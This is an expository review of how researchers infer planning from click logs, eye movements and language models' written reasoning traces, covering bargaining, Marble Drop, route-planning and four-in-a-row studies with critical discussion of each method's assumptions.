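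Untrained players offered $2.11 on average. Offers like this are hard to interpret on their own because players can reach similar offers for different reasons. A player who wants an equal split offers $2.50, but so does a selfish player who looks only one round ahead and thinks Player 2 could refuse and keep the whole second amount. The fair player needs to open only the first box, while the selfish one has to open the second.

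The untrained players spent 60 to 75 per cent of their looking time on the first amount, 20 to 30 per cent on the second and only 5 to 10 per cent on the third. They mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones. By Crawford's account, 19 per cent never looked at the second amount and 10 per cent never looked at the third. Those players can't have solved the game by backward induction, even if they happened to make the right offer. This is true even if they also cared about fairness, because that calculation needs the later amounts too. A player who offers $1.25 without opening the last box will make the wrong offer when the amount inside changes. If that amount were $0.50, for example, the right offer would be $2.00.

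Players who opened the last box only briefly are harder to interpret, because reading a number doesn't take long. For comparison, the researchers needed a record of people who were using backward induction. They told a group that a computer would act as a rational, selfish player, then had them play four games against it. Next, they taught the same people backward induction, but not how to search the boxes, and had them play the computer again. The players' searches had changed only slightly before the training. Afterward, they came close to the pattern expected of backward induction, which starts with the third amount and works back to the first.

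| Opponent and training | Average opening offer |
|---|---|
| Another person, no training | $2.11 |
| Computer, no training | $1.84 |
| Computer, after training | $1.22 |
| Backward induction by selfish players | $1.25 |

Replacing the human opponent with a computer lowered the average offer by $0.27, and training lowered it by another $0.62. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited calculation explained most of the generosity and fairness some of it. Crawford reads their analysis as suggesting that each explained roughly half. The table can't show which reading is right, because a computer opponent removes the player's uncertainty about what the other side will do as well as any wish to be fair. Training also had less effect when the opponent was human. In games between trained and untrained people, Johnson and colleagues found that offers ended up halfway between $2.11 and the backward-induction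 offer.

Untrained players who more often opened the later boxes or moved backwards between rounds tended to make or accept offers closer to the backward-induction solution. The tendency was weak, so a player's searches did not predict their offers well.

### Which players find the solution

Brocas, Carrillo and Sachdeva (2018), in *The path to equilibrium in sequential and simultaneous games*, found a much stronger link between search and choice. They used games for three, four or six players in which everyone chooses between two actions, X and Y. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and that of one other player. This is one of the four-player games:

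| Player | Whose action matters | X if other picks X | X if other picks Y | Y if other picks X | Y if other picks Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Player 3 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | Player 2 | 38 | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| 2 | Player 1 | 14 | 36 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | Player 4 | 34 | 26 | 20 | 12 |

Player 1 does better with X whatever Player 4 does. Player 2 should therefore choose Y, which gives her 30 rather than 14. That means Player 3 should choose Y for 32 rather than 18, and Player 4 should choose X for 25 rather than 14. These choices are the game's equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own action.

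In the simultaneous version, everyone chooses at once. In the sequential version, Player 4 chooses first and Player 1 last, and each player sees the earlier choices. The equilibrium is the same in both, and seeing the earlier choices doesn't help anyone work it out.

The researchers checked whether each player had opened all the payoffs needed to find their own equilibrium action, which for Player 4 in this game is ten of the sixteen. They also checked whether the player had at some point looked through the payoffs in the order of the solution, starting with Player 1's and ending with their own. Players who met either standard chose the equilibrium action more often than players who didn't, by 30 to 80 percentage points depending on the type of game.

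Those figures compare people who searched in different ways, not the two versions of the game. The sequential version produced only slightly more equilibrium choices in the simplest games, though the difference was clearer in harder ones. In their 2016 working paper, Brocas and colleagues break the figures down by difficulty. In the simplest games, the gap was 30 to 60 points between people who did and didn't open all the necessary payoffs, and 40 to 70 points between those who did and didn't look in the right order. In the harder games, both gaps were 50 to 80 points.

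A player who guesses between two actions will be right half the time. A gap of 80 points means that players who didn't search properly chose the equilibrium action at most 20 per cent of the time, which is much worse than guessing. They were probably following some rule that led them away from the equilibrium action. In the game above, for example, anyone who ignores the other players and picks the action with the higher average payoff will be wrong in every role except Player 1's.

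The gaps don't show that making people open more boxes would improve their choices. The researchers didn't decide which boxes each person opened, and people who already knew how to solve such games would have known where to look.

The logs also showed that players who chose correctly searched differently in the two versions. In the simultaneous version, they looked back and forth among everyone's payoffs before finding the player whose best action didn't depend on anyone else. In the sequential version, they went straight to the last mover, who was always that player. From there, players in both versions worked through the remaining steps equally quickly. Their choices alone would not have shown that the starting point was harder to find in the simultaneous version.

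### Planning a route one click at a time

In bargaining, a player has only three amounts to open. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues adapted Mouselab to route planning, where there are many more ways to search. Their map has twelve locations, each hiding a reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. The player chooses one of three first locations. Each leads to a single second location, which leads to two possible final ones, so there are six routes. Before setting off, the player can click on any location to reveal its reward, losing 1 point per click.

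Suppose one player follows each route to its end before looking at the next, while another opens all the first locations, then all the second and then all the final ones. Once they have opened everything, both will pick the same route, unless there is a tie for the best. Only their clicks can distinguish the two strategies. A later version of the task, with eight possible routes, allowed more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks.

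The researchers treat planning as a series of decisions, each with a cost. At any moment, the player knows some rewards and not others, and can either reveal another one or stop and take the route that looks best. The player's aim is to maximize

expected reward of the chosen route − λ × number of clicks,

where λ is the cost of a click, here 1 point. At the start, every unopened location has an expected reward of 0, so every route does too. If the player opens one location and finds 10 or 5, a route through it is now worth that much on average. If the number is negative, the player can avoid it and take a route still worth 0. The average of 10, 5, 0 and 0 is 3.75, or 2.75 after the fee, so one click is better than none. An ideal planner repeats this calculation after each click, taking into account what further clicks might reveal, and stops when looking further is no longer worth the cost.

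The researchers compared this ideal planner with several standard search strategies, using data from 51 people who each solved 30 problems. The ideal planner predicted people's clicks best, but it was only 11.5 per cent better than random clicking on a standard measure of fit. One reason is that many clicks are interchangeable, so no model could predict which one a person would make. People also departed from the ideal in 45 per cent of their planning decisions. In about two-thirds of those cases they opened a different location, and in most of the rest they stopped too early. These mistakes could not have been told apart from people's routes alone.

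The clicks are also unusually good evidence that people used the numbers they opened. In 98.6 per cent of trials, people made the best moves available given the rewards they had revealed. But the ideal planner is itself an as-if model and doesn't explain how people decide where to click.

The clearest departure from the ideal was that people preferred to search forwards. Callaway and colleagues found that they preferred first locations to second ones, by 72.6 per cent to 10.0 per cent. Opening one before the other gives the ideal planner no advantage, because each first location leads to only one second location and the two therefore always lie on the same routes.

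A later experiment also let people open locations in any order. When rewards at every step were equally variable, 92.4 per cent of clicks were on locations that followed directly from the start or from one already opened, compared with 75.5 per cent for the ideal planner. But when the largest gains and losses were at the end of the routes, people were most likely to open a final location first. People therefore seem to search forwards by default, but can search differently when they have a reason to. The instructions made clear where the largest rewards could be, whereas untrained bargainers had to work out for themselves that the later amounts mattered, which may be why they kept searching forwards.

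### Whether clicking changes how people plan

The main objection to these experiments is that having to open boxes may change how people plan. People must deliberately uncover each number, when they might otherwise have taken it in at a glance. In the bargaining game they can see only one amount at a time, so they have to remember more. On the route map the opened rewards stay visible, which makes planning easier than doing it in their heads. A fee or a delay after each click also gives people a reason to plan less. Some versions of the route task let people open only locations next to the start or next to ones already opened, which forces them to search forwards.

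Untrained players in the bargaining experiment made offers much like those in earlier studies. Crawford takes this to suggest that having to look up the amounts didn't significantly affect their decisions. But similar offers don't show that the players reasoned the same way.

The evidence from route planning is a little better because it concerns the search itself. People tended to look further along promising routes and to drop those that began with large losses, as earlier researchers had inferred from moves alone. They also searched forwards when nothing required it, which suggests that they already had the habit. They still preferred to search forwards with a different display, when they planned a road trip by typing the names of cities to see hotel prices. Only 7.2 per cent of look-ups skipped ahead to a city that didn't follow from the start or from one already checked, though people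 skipped ahead more often when there was more to gain from it.

This evidence is all indirect, because none of it compares the same planning with and without boxes. Comparisons of mouse and eye recordings come closer to a direct test.

Even if clicking doesn't change how people plan, a log of clicks records only how they gather information, which is one part of planning. Gathering information is a large part of planning on the route map, because once the numbers are open the player only has to add them up. In chess, the player can see every piece from the start and the hard work is imagining positions that aren't on the board, so there would be nothing useful to hide in the boxes.

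## What eye movements show about planning

Unlike Mouselab, an eye tracker works even in a task like chess, because it records where people look without hiding anything or asking them to click. Researchers who treat the recording as evidence of reasoning rely on the eye-mind assumption that people look at whatever they are thinking about. The assumption is often reasonable, but people can think about something without looking at it, or look at something without using it.

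### The Marble Drop experiment

*What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind* (Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, 2012) used eye tracking to find out how people solve the stopping game. In their version, Marble Drop, a white marble falls into one of four bins, A to D, and players steer it by opening trapdoors. Each bin contains a blue marble and an orange one, in various shades. Each player wants the white marble to land in a bin where the marble of their own colour is as dark as possible. The researchers used colours instead of numbers to discourage arithmetic rules, such as keeping the other player's payoff as low as possible.

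Twenty-three first-year psychology students played as Player 1 against a computer. They knew the computer would aim for its own darkest marble and take their last decision into account. After 20 training games, they played two sets of 32 games and chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Backward induction and forward reasoning with backtracking both give the right move, so these choices couldn't show which method the students used.

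The eye tracker measured each student's gaze 500 times a second. Turning these measurements into evidence for one procedure took several steps, each with its own assumption.

Software first grouped the measurements into fixations, short periods when the gaze rests on one place. This step assumes that people take in the information they need during fixations, not from the edge of their vision.

The researchers then had to match each fixation to a marble. The bins were small, and a slightly miscalibrated tracker could have placed a fixation outside the correct bin. So they used an algorithm to group each student's fixations into four clusters, one for each bin, and divide each cluster in two, one half for each player's marble. This assumes that a student looking at the blue marble isn't also considering the orange one next to it.

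Next, they wrote out the fixations in each game as a sequence of letters, with capitals for Player 1's marbles and lowercase for Player 2's. Students often looked at the same marbles again, so the researchers collapsed repeated patterns, changing AaAaBbCd to AaBbCd, for example. They assumed students looked again because they had forgotten something, not because they were taking a new step in their reasoning.

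Finally, they compared each sequence with those the two procedures predict. They assumed, as Crawford does with boxes, that people look at two payoffs one after the other when comparing them. For backward induction, the pairs are D and C, c and b, and B and A. Each pair can come in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. Under forward reasoning with backtracking, the gaze should pass forwards through the game and then go back. The researchers also allowed eight versions of this sequence.

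They measured similarity by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Suppose a student's sequence is DdCcbBA, and the closest prediction from backward induction is DCcbBA. Deleting the d makes them identical, so the edit distance is 1. To allow for differences in length, they divided the distance by the length of the longer sequence, which is 7 here, so the normalized distance is 1/7, or about 0.14. Scores range from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible match.

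In the last 32 games, the students' sequences were closer on average to forward reasoning with backtracking than to backward induction. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t(22) = 5.64, p < 0.001). Forward reasoning also fitted better than a baseline made by shuffling each student's own sequences (t(22) = 4.91).

The comparison between the two procedures wasn't quite even, though. Meijering and colleagues treated the backtracking part as essentially the same as backward induction, so the sequences for forward reasoning contained an extra forward pass and were longer. Longer predictions have an advantage when people look around a lot. If a student's sequence has 20 letters, a prediction of 6 letters can't score below 14/20, while a prediction of 10 letters could score as low as 10/20. Length may therefore explain part of the gap between forward reasoning and backward induction,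 but it doesn't explain why the original sequences fit better than the shuffled ones, which were just as long.

The students sometimes looked backwards. The researchers also examined every run of three fixations on different bins, such as B, C, D (forwards) or D, C, B (backwards). Among the most common runs, forward and backward ones were about equally frequent. Forward runs were most likely in the first two seconds of a game, while backward runs were spread over the first five. Late backward runs fit both backward induction and forward reasoning, which can include backtracking. Early ones are harder to explain as backtracking, so Meijering and colleagues concluded that the students used backward induction in at least some games.

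### Reasoning forwards or just reading the display

The students may have first looked from left to right just to see which marbles were there, before they began to reason. This would be a serious problem for the experiment, because someone who reads the display and then uses backward induction will look forwards and then backwards, much as forward reasoning with backtracking predicts. For example, a student might read his own marbles in order and then work backwards, producing the sequence ABCDCcbBA. It takes three deletions to turn this into DCcbBA, the closest sequence predicted by backward induction, so the normalized distance is 3/9, or about 0.33, even though the student solved the game by backward induction.

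Meijering and colleagues reply that the students kept looking at the trapdoors throughout the experiment, between looks at the marbles. The trapdoors were the same in every game, so the students didn't need to look at them to find out what was there. A better explanation is that they were thinking about what would happen if a player opened one.

This is good evidence that the students were doing more than reading the display, but it doesn't show which direction they were reasoning in. Someone using backward induction also has to think about what each player would do at each trapdoor. And the researchers compared the two procedures only with sequences of fixations on marbles, so looks at trapdoors didn't affect which procedure fitted better.

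The layout made the problem worse because the first decision was on the left and the last on the right, so forward reasoning ran in the same direction as reading. Reversing the display would help separate the two. *Computational elements of natural vision* also discusses evidence that people plan sequences of eye movements, so they may look at things in an order that helps them gather information efficiently but think about them in a different order.

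The experiment also left out the games in which A holds Player 1's darkest marble, because the researchers wanted every game to require reasoning about the other player. Forward reasoning ends at once in these games, so they could have distinguished the procedures most clearly. A student who chose correctly without ever looking at Player 2's marbles could not have used backward induction.

The evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that the students usually began by looking forwards, but it is weaker evidence that they reasoned forwards.

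### Planning a route by looking

In *Revealing human planning strategies with eye-tracking*, Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) designed a task in which people can't easily read the whole display before planning. Eleven locations lie on a circle, connected by arrows. Each location either leads to two others or ends the route, and moving to it gains or loses 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The player has 15 seconds to plan a route and follow it to an end. Connected locations needn't be next to each other on the screen, and the connections and points change on every trial.

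The points at a location appear only while the player is looking at it, an arrangement called a gaze-contingent display. It works like Mouselab, but with eye movements instead of mouse movements. The arrows are always visible, however, so players may be able to follow some without looking directly at them.

The researchers analyzed 2,585 trials from 28 participants, after excluding 200 that timed out and 15 with display faults. Participants earned 75 per cent of the possible reward. A myopic player, who always moved to the better of the next two locations, would have earned 73 per cent, so the totals are weak evidence of whether people planned. Their individual choices are more informative, because participants were more likely to choose a location if it led to better rewards later on, which a purely myopic player would ignore.

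Even so, later rewards had only 57 per cent as much influence on participants' choices as immediate ones. The choices alone don't show whether participants gave later rewards less weight or didn't consider them at all. The gaze data suggest that they often didn't consider them. Before making their first move, participants looked at each location one step away 1.55 times on average, but at each location five steps away only 0.26 times. When the researchers analysed only rewards that the participant had seen, later rewards had 94 per cent as much influence as immediate ones.

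This is a good example of what gaze data can add to choice data. It doesn't prove that participants would have chosen differently if they had looked further, because some may have stopped looking once they had decided.

Later rewards affected where participants looked too. When they looked from a location to one of the two locations it led to, they tended to pick the one they had already found to offer better rewards, counting immediate and later rewards about equally.

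Callaway and colleagues also used the order of fixations to test two well-known search methods from computer science. Best-first search always extends the route that looks most promising so far. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly simulates a whole journey from the current location to an end, using earlier results to decide which journeys to try next. The table shows the three kinds of gaze shift that were more common than expected by chance. A location's "children" are the two locations it leads to, its "parent" is the location that leads to it, and its "sibling" is its parent's other child.

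| Gaze moves to | Share of all shifts | Best-first search | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| a child | 38% | expected | expected |
| the sibling | 17% | expected | not expected |
| the parent | 12% | expected in some versions | not expected |

The looks at siblings and parents count against Monte Carlo tree search, in which each simulated journey only goes forwards. Best-first search doesn't fit the data perfectly either. It predicts that the points collected earlier on a route affect whether a person continues along it, but they had no detectable effect. Participants also kept returning to locations they had already seen, especially good ones, which best-first search doesn't require. The researchers suggest that people combine the two methods. People may remember the rewards well enough but not all the unfinished routes, so they have to retrace the arrows to find where to search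 next.

The case against Monte Carlo tree search also depends on people looking at every location they think about. A shift to a sibling might begin a new simulated journey if the person remembered the starting location and didn't need to look at it again. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for shifts back to the first options on a route.

They also discuss the objection that eye movements show only how people gather information, not how they plan. They reply that people often do both at once, as when they study a map or a chessboard, and that most eye-tracking research on simpler choices also relies on the eye-mind assumption. The examples are a good reason to study planning this way, but other researchers' use of the assumption isn't evidence that it is true.

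One of their own results shows how inferring people's thoughts from their eye movements can fail. If people consider a reward each time they look at it, looking again at a loss of 8 points should make them more reluctant to go there. Repeated looks had no such effect and, if anything, made people more likely to choose the location, whatever its reward. The researchers suspect that people looked again to follow the arrows, not to reconsider the points. If so, the tracker correctly recorded where participants looked, but an observer would be wrong to infer that they were considering the number they saw.

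The researchers had already removed one source of this kind of error by excluding fixations that came immediately before a move to the same location (15 per cent of the total). In those cases, participants may only have been guiding the cursor to a location they had already chosen.

### Choosing before the options appear

People can also finish planning before there is anything to look at. In *Gaze data reveal distinct choice processes underlying model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2016) recorded the eye movements of 43 people doing the two-step task. They used each person's choices to estimate how model-based that person was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and split the group at the median.

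At the start of each trial, participants looked at the centre of the screen for two seconds. Two symbols then appeared in random positions, and the participants chose one. In 45 per cent of cases, the more model-based group looked at only one symbol before choosing, compared with 32 per cent for the more model-free group. The more model-based group also tended to look first at the symbol their earlier choices suggested they would prefer, especially when they had a strong preference. The more model-free group showed no such tendency.

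How long people looked at each symbol also mattered less for the model-based group's choices. When model-free participants had looked longer at the last symbol they saw than at the other one, they were 27 per cent more likely to choose it, compared with 13 per cent for model-based participants.

Konovalov and Krajbich conclude that model-based participants had often made their choice before the symbols appeared. These participants then used their peripheral vision to find the symbol they wanted, and looked at it to select it. Model-free participants seemed to compare the symbols on the spot. Response times would not have revealed this difference, because the two groups took about equally long.

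Their conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to infer planning from gaze. The participants who planned most had the least informative eye movements at the moment of choice, because they had probably planned after the previous trial. An observer who saw someone look at one symbol and choose it immediately might think the person hadn't planned.

It also affects how to interpret the brain-imaging experiment with faces and tools, in which people's brain activity at the time of choice reflected the kind of picture they would see next. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that activity recorded when the options appear may come from looking for an option the person has already chosen. In the imaging experiment, people didn't know whether they would be choosing between faces or tools, but they could have decided in advance that they wanted to reach a scene.

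Knowing in advance what to choose doesn't prove that a person planned, because someone following one of the habits that Akam and colleagues describe would also know which symbol to look for. The second part of the experiment provides better evidence. The chance that each symbol would lead to its usual place now varied from trial to trial, and coloured bars under the symbols showed by how much. Planning uses the information in the bars, unlike a habit based only on where the last reward came from. Participants whose choices had been more model-based in the first part looked at the bars 75 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the others. The correlation was modest (0.37), but it suggests that the model-based group cared more about where their choices would lead.

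### Thinking about things that aren't visible

People's eye movements sometimes reveal something about their thinking even when they can't see what they are thinking about. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed people an H-shaped maze and a ball that disappeared on entering it. The ball turned left or right, then up or down, and stopped at one of four exits. Sounds marked when it entered, when it made its second turn and when it stopped. People had to work out which exit it had reached by comparing the times between the sounds with the lengths of the passages.

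One way to do this is to compare all four exits at once. Another is to choose left or right after the first interval, then up or down after the second, going back to consider the other side if neither exit fits the second interval well. With perfect memory, both procedures give the same answers. But people remember the intervals imperfectly, which makes going back less reliable, so the two procedures produce different errors. Of the procedures compared, choosing a side and sometimes going back best fitted the choices of 47 online participants.

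Ramadan and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of four other people in the laboratory. These participants often looked to the left or right early on and sometimes switched sides after the last sound. They switched more often when they had first looked towards the wrong side (p = 0.018), as would be expected if they were correcting an earlier decision. The eye movements support the same procedure as the choices, though four people are too few to show how common it is. The maze stayed on the screen, so participants may have made some of these looks to check the passage lengths.

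*Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (Choi, Alefantis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in people and monkeys choosing between two targets that appeared one after the other. The subjects' eyes followed the position of a target they could no longer see, and these eye movements predicted when they would change their decision. Gaze can therefore reflect what someone remembers as well as what they are trying to find out. But people can think without moving their eyes, so a lack of eye movements doesn't show that no planning took place.

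Gaze can also predict what people will choose without showing how they reached the decision. In *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation*, Knopp, Auras and colleagues (2025) asked people to watch two animated walking figures and judge which was based on a real person's movements and which was generated by a model. Participants' gaze predicted which answer they would give, but not which answer was correct.

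### Tracing routes backwards and forwards

Navigation is useful for studying planning because a person's gaze may follow the route they are planning. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* (2022), Zhu, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had 13 people navigate to goals in virtual arenas with low walls. Each goal disappeared soon after they looked at it, and they had to go to where it had been. Before and during the journey, their eyes sometimes swept quickly along the route they would take, either towards the goal or back from it.

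| Share of time spent on | Before moving | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| backward sweeps | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| forward sweeps | 5.2% | 10.5% |

Zhu and colleagues take this to suggest that people initially plan mainly by working backwards from the goal. But before moving, people spent almost as much time on forward sweeps as on backward ones. The order of the sweeps is better evidence, because when the first sweep came before the person moved, it was more likely to go backwards. The researchers also acknowledge that people may find an open path with their peripheral vision and then follow it with their eyes. In that case the sweep would come after the person had found the route and wouldn't show how they found it.

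In a more recent study, *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) looked for signs that people divide a route into stages. They gave 34 people 15 seconds to study a map before navigating from memory. At first, people's eyes made large jumps around the map. Later, the jumps became shorter, the fixations became longer, and people looked closer to the route they eventually took. The researchers interpret this as hierarchical planning, in which people choose their main destinations first and then work out the details.

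That is plausible, but people might produce the same pattern without planning in stages. They could survey an unfamiliar map, find a complete route and then spend the remaining time memorizing it because the map was about to disappear. Gordon and colleagues note that they couldn't directly measure the plans people formed.

### Summary measures and averages

Researchers often reduce a set of fixations to a few numbers, which makes people easier to compare but discards some of the evidence. *Finding your Way Out* (Kadner, Willkomm and colleagues, 2023) measured how deeply and how broadly seven people searched mazes with their eyes. Suppose there are two squares one step ahead of a player and two squares two steps ahead, and the player looks at one of the nearer squares and both of the farther ones. The depth of the search is the average distance to the squares the player looked at, (1 + 2 +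 2)/3, or about 1.67. The breadth is the average of the proportions viewed at each distance, (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75.

By these measures, people looked less far ahead in mazes with more junctions, while the breadth of their search stayed about the same. This suggests that they adjusted their planning to the number of alternatives. But the measures ignore the order in which people looked at the squares, so someone who worked backwards from the furthest square would get the same scores as someone who worked forwards from the nearest.

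Gordon and colleagues estimated planning depth in a similar way. They drew the shortest paths through one, two, three or four possible goals and credited each person with the depth that best matched where they had looked. Paths through four goals matched best in 30.1 per cent of trials for the most successful third of participants and 26.7 per cent for the least successful third. The difference is small, and someone could look at all four goals without planning a route through them. The method also always assigns one of the four depths, even if none fits well.

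Averages can also hide differences between people, or between one trial and the next. In Marble Drop, forward reasoning fit better on average, but not every student necessarily used it. The same average could result if some students always reasoned forwards and others backwards, or if every student switched between the two. The early backward runs show that the pattern was mixed, but not which explanation is right.

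Dividing people into groups can create a similar problem. The median score in the two-step experiment was 0.3, so someone with a score of 0.35 belonged to the "model-based" group even though their choices were more model-free than model-based. Konovalov and Krajbich also checked their main results using individual scores, and they acknowledge that neither group relied on a single process.

In the route-planning experiment, people became gradually less likely to continue along the same route the further ahead they had looked. An average across people could show this gradual decline even if each person had a strict limit, as long as some stopped after two steps and others after three or four. Callaway and colleagues therefore examined each participant separately and found gradual declines there too. These individual curves may still not rule out strict limits, because each one is an average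 over many trials. A person who stopped strictly after two steps on some trials and after four on others would also show a gradual decline.

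## Whether a model's written reasoning drives its decision

A language model's written reasoning seems to be a fuller record than clicks or eye movements. Someone may look at a marble for many reasons, but written reasoning can include the move being considered, the opponent's predicted reply and the reason for preferring another move.

The text can take part in the reasoning, though, unlike an eye-tracking record. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from the question and everything it has written so far. Its written reasoning is therefore part of the input to its answer. The model can use the text to do a calculation that it couldn't do in a single pass through the network, much as people use paper for long multiplication.

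But the model may not use what it has written. Suppose a model playing game 2 of the stopping game writes that B gives it the highest payoff, that Player 2 would continue past B, and that it should therefore stop. This reads like forward reasoning with backtracking, and the model may have depended on those steps. It could also have produced the same text and move by settling on "stop" as soon as it read the payoffs and then writing a justification.

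Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that most such training does not score the text a model writes before its answer. The training reinforces any text that tends to come before a right answer, whether or not the text describes how the model found it.

### Search trees from a board game

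In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the lookahead they write down. They ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The researchers could get only summaries of the reasoning from 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so they analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning texts.

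They then had GPT-5 turn each text into a search tree containing every move the model had explicitly considered. The first level of the tree contains the model's candidate moves, the second contains the opponent's replies, the third contains the model's answers to those replies, and so on.

A person also built trees by hand for 140 of the texts. GPT-5's tree was identical to the handmade one in 75 per cent of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single move. GPT-5 was less accurate at deeper levels, but it left out real moves about as often as it added false ones, so it didn't make the trees systematically too shallow.

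The trees were shallow anyway. Each model's deepest line averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred a depth of roughly five moves for people. Models that considered more candidate moves won more games (p = 0.0025). Once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves, models that looked further ahead did no better (p = 0.82), although a comparison of so few models could miss a modest benefit.

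### Valuing a move with and without lookahead

To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from its tree. They gave every position s a score h(s). The score adds up the player's features, such as central pieces and unblocked pairs and threes, and subtracts the opponent's. They compared three rules for turning these scores into the value V(s) of a position.

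- **Full-tree rule:** if the tree goes no further than s, V(s) = h(s). Otherwise, V(s) is the highest value among the next positions if the model is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.
- **Myopic rule:** V(s) = h(s) for the position immediately after each candidate move, whatever the tree contains beyond it.
- **Discounted rule:** V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest value among the next positions, chosen as in the full-tree rule). If the tree goes no further, V(s) = h(s).

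The full-tree rule applies backward induction to the part of the game that the model wrote about. The discounted rule uses a number γ, between 0 and 1, to set how much later positions matter. It becomes the full-tree rule when γ is 1 and the myopic rule when γ is 0.

Suppose a model considers two moves, P and Q, and two replies to each:

| Move | Score after the move | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value | Myopic value | Discounted value (γ = 0.5) |
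|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

P looks better at first, but the opponent has a strong reply to it. The myopic rule therefore chooses P, while the full-tree rule chooses Q. The discounted rule values P at 5 − 4γ and Q at 3 − γ, so it chooses P whenever γ is below 2/3.

As in the behavioural tests, the researchers made each candidate's probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value. In this example, the model plays P with probability 0.88 under the myopic rule and 0.27 under the full-tree rule, so playing P favours the myopic rule by about 3.3 to 1.

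The researchers fitted the rules to 13 models, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all of them. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model.

They also checked whether their method could tell the rules apart, by simulating players who followed each rule and fitting both rules to the simulated moves. For 12 of the 13 models, the method identified the right rule whichever rule had generated the moves. When they repeated the main analysis with a more general way of scoring positions, the myopic rule still fitted better for every model. But γ was now 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them, so those models may have given later positions some weight.

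The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule. The 140 hand-built trees contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so the models had written no reply to at least three-quarters of the candidates. The full-tree rule scores candidates without a reply right after the model's own move, but scores the others after the opponent has answered, when the position will often look worse. If models mostly write out replies to the moves they like best, the rule will undervalue those moves. The simulations don't address this problem, because they only test whether the method can recognise players who follow one of the two rules.

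Chen and colleagues also compared these rules with one that ignored the tree and scored every legal move. That rule did worse, which they took as evidence that the trees help predict moves. But part of the advantage comes from how the trees were made and selected. GPT-5 had instructions to include the final choice among the candidates, and the researchers excluded turns on which the chosen move was missing from the tree. The tree-based rules had a shorter list to choose from, and it always included the move the model chose.

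### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues then used a causal intervention, which doesn't depend on any scoring rule. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, first labelled each paragraph of three models' written reasoning by the candidate move it concerned and how far ahead it went. The researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning, gave each model its edited text and had it choose a move without writing any more reasoning.

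They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answer. Removing these paragraphs alone changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. They then removed the chosen move's whole branch, which is every paragraph that discussed it as a candidate, and restored the text in stages. For comparison, they did the same with the longest branch about a move the model had rejected. The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move.

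| Text removed, besides the final decision | Branch of the chosen move | Longest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Whole branch, except first-level text | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Whole branch, except first-level text and replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written reasoning affected the models' decisions. Removing similar text about a rejected move had almost no effect, so the changes in their decisions didn't come from shortening the text. Most of the influence came from paragraphs that discussed only the candidate move. Restoring those paragraphs nearly always returned the models to their original choice, and also restoring the discussion of the opponent's replies made little further difference.

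This is good evidence that the models could make their final choice without rereading the deeper lookahead, but weaker evidence that the lookahead had played no part. A model might work through several replies and then write, "So this move is very strong." The researchers would count that sentence as first-level text because it mentions only the candidate move, even though it depends on what the model found further ahead. A better test would delete the lookahead as soon as the model had written it, then let the model write the rest of its reasoning again.

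The experiment also suggests that some of the work of choosing a move never appears in the text. Even after the researchers removed the whole branch, the models chose the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of cases. They may have relied on their opening description of the board, which stayed in place, or evaluated the position internally without writing it out. Having each model play without any written reasoning would help show how well it can choose moves internally. The researchers discarded any edit that removed more than 85 per cent of the text.

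Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write lookahead and then ignore it. It may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or it may have learned rules of thumb that don't need them. It may also be bad at predicting distant positions, in which case ignoring its predictions would be sensible. The researchers studied only four-in-a-row, and a model that ignores its lookahead there might use it elsewhere.

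### Models that write about the wrong maze

Researchers can control what a model learns to write by training it from scratch. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, training networks with about 380 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on mazes in a 30-by-30 grid.

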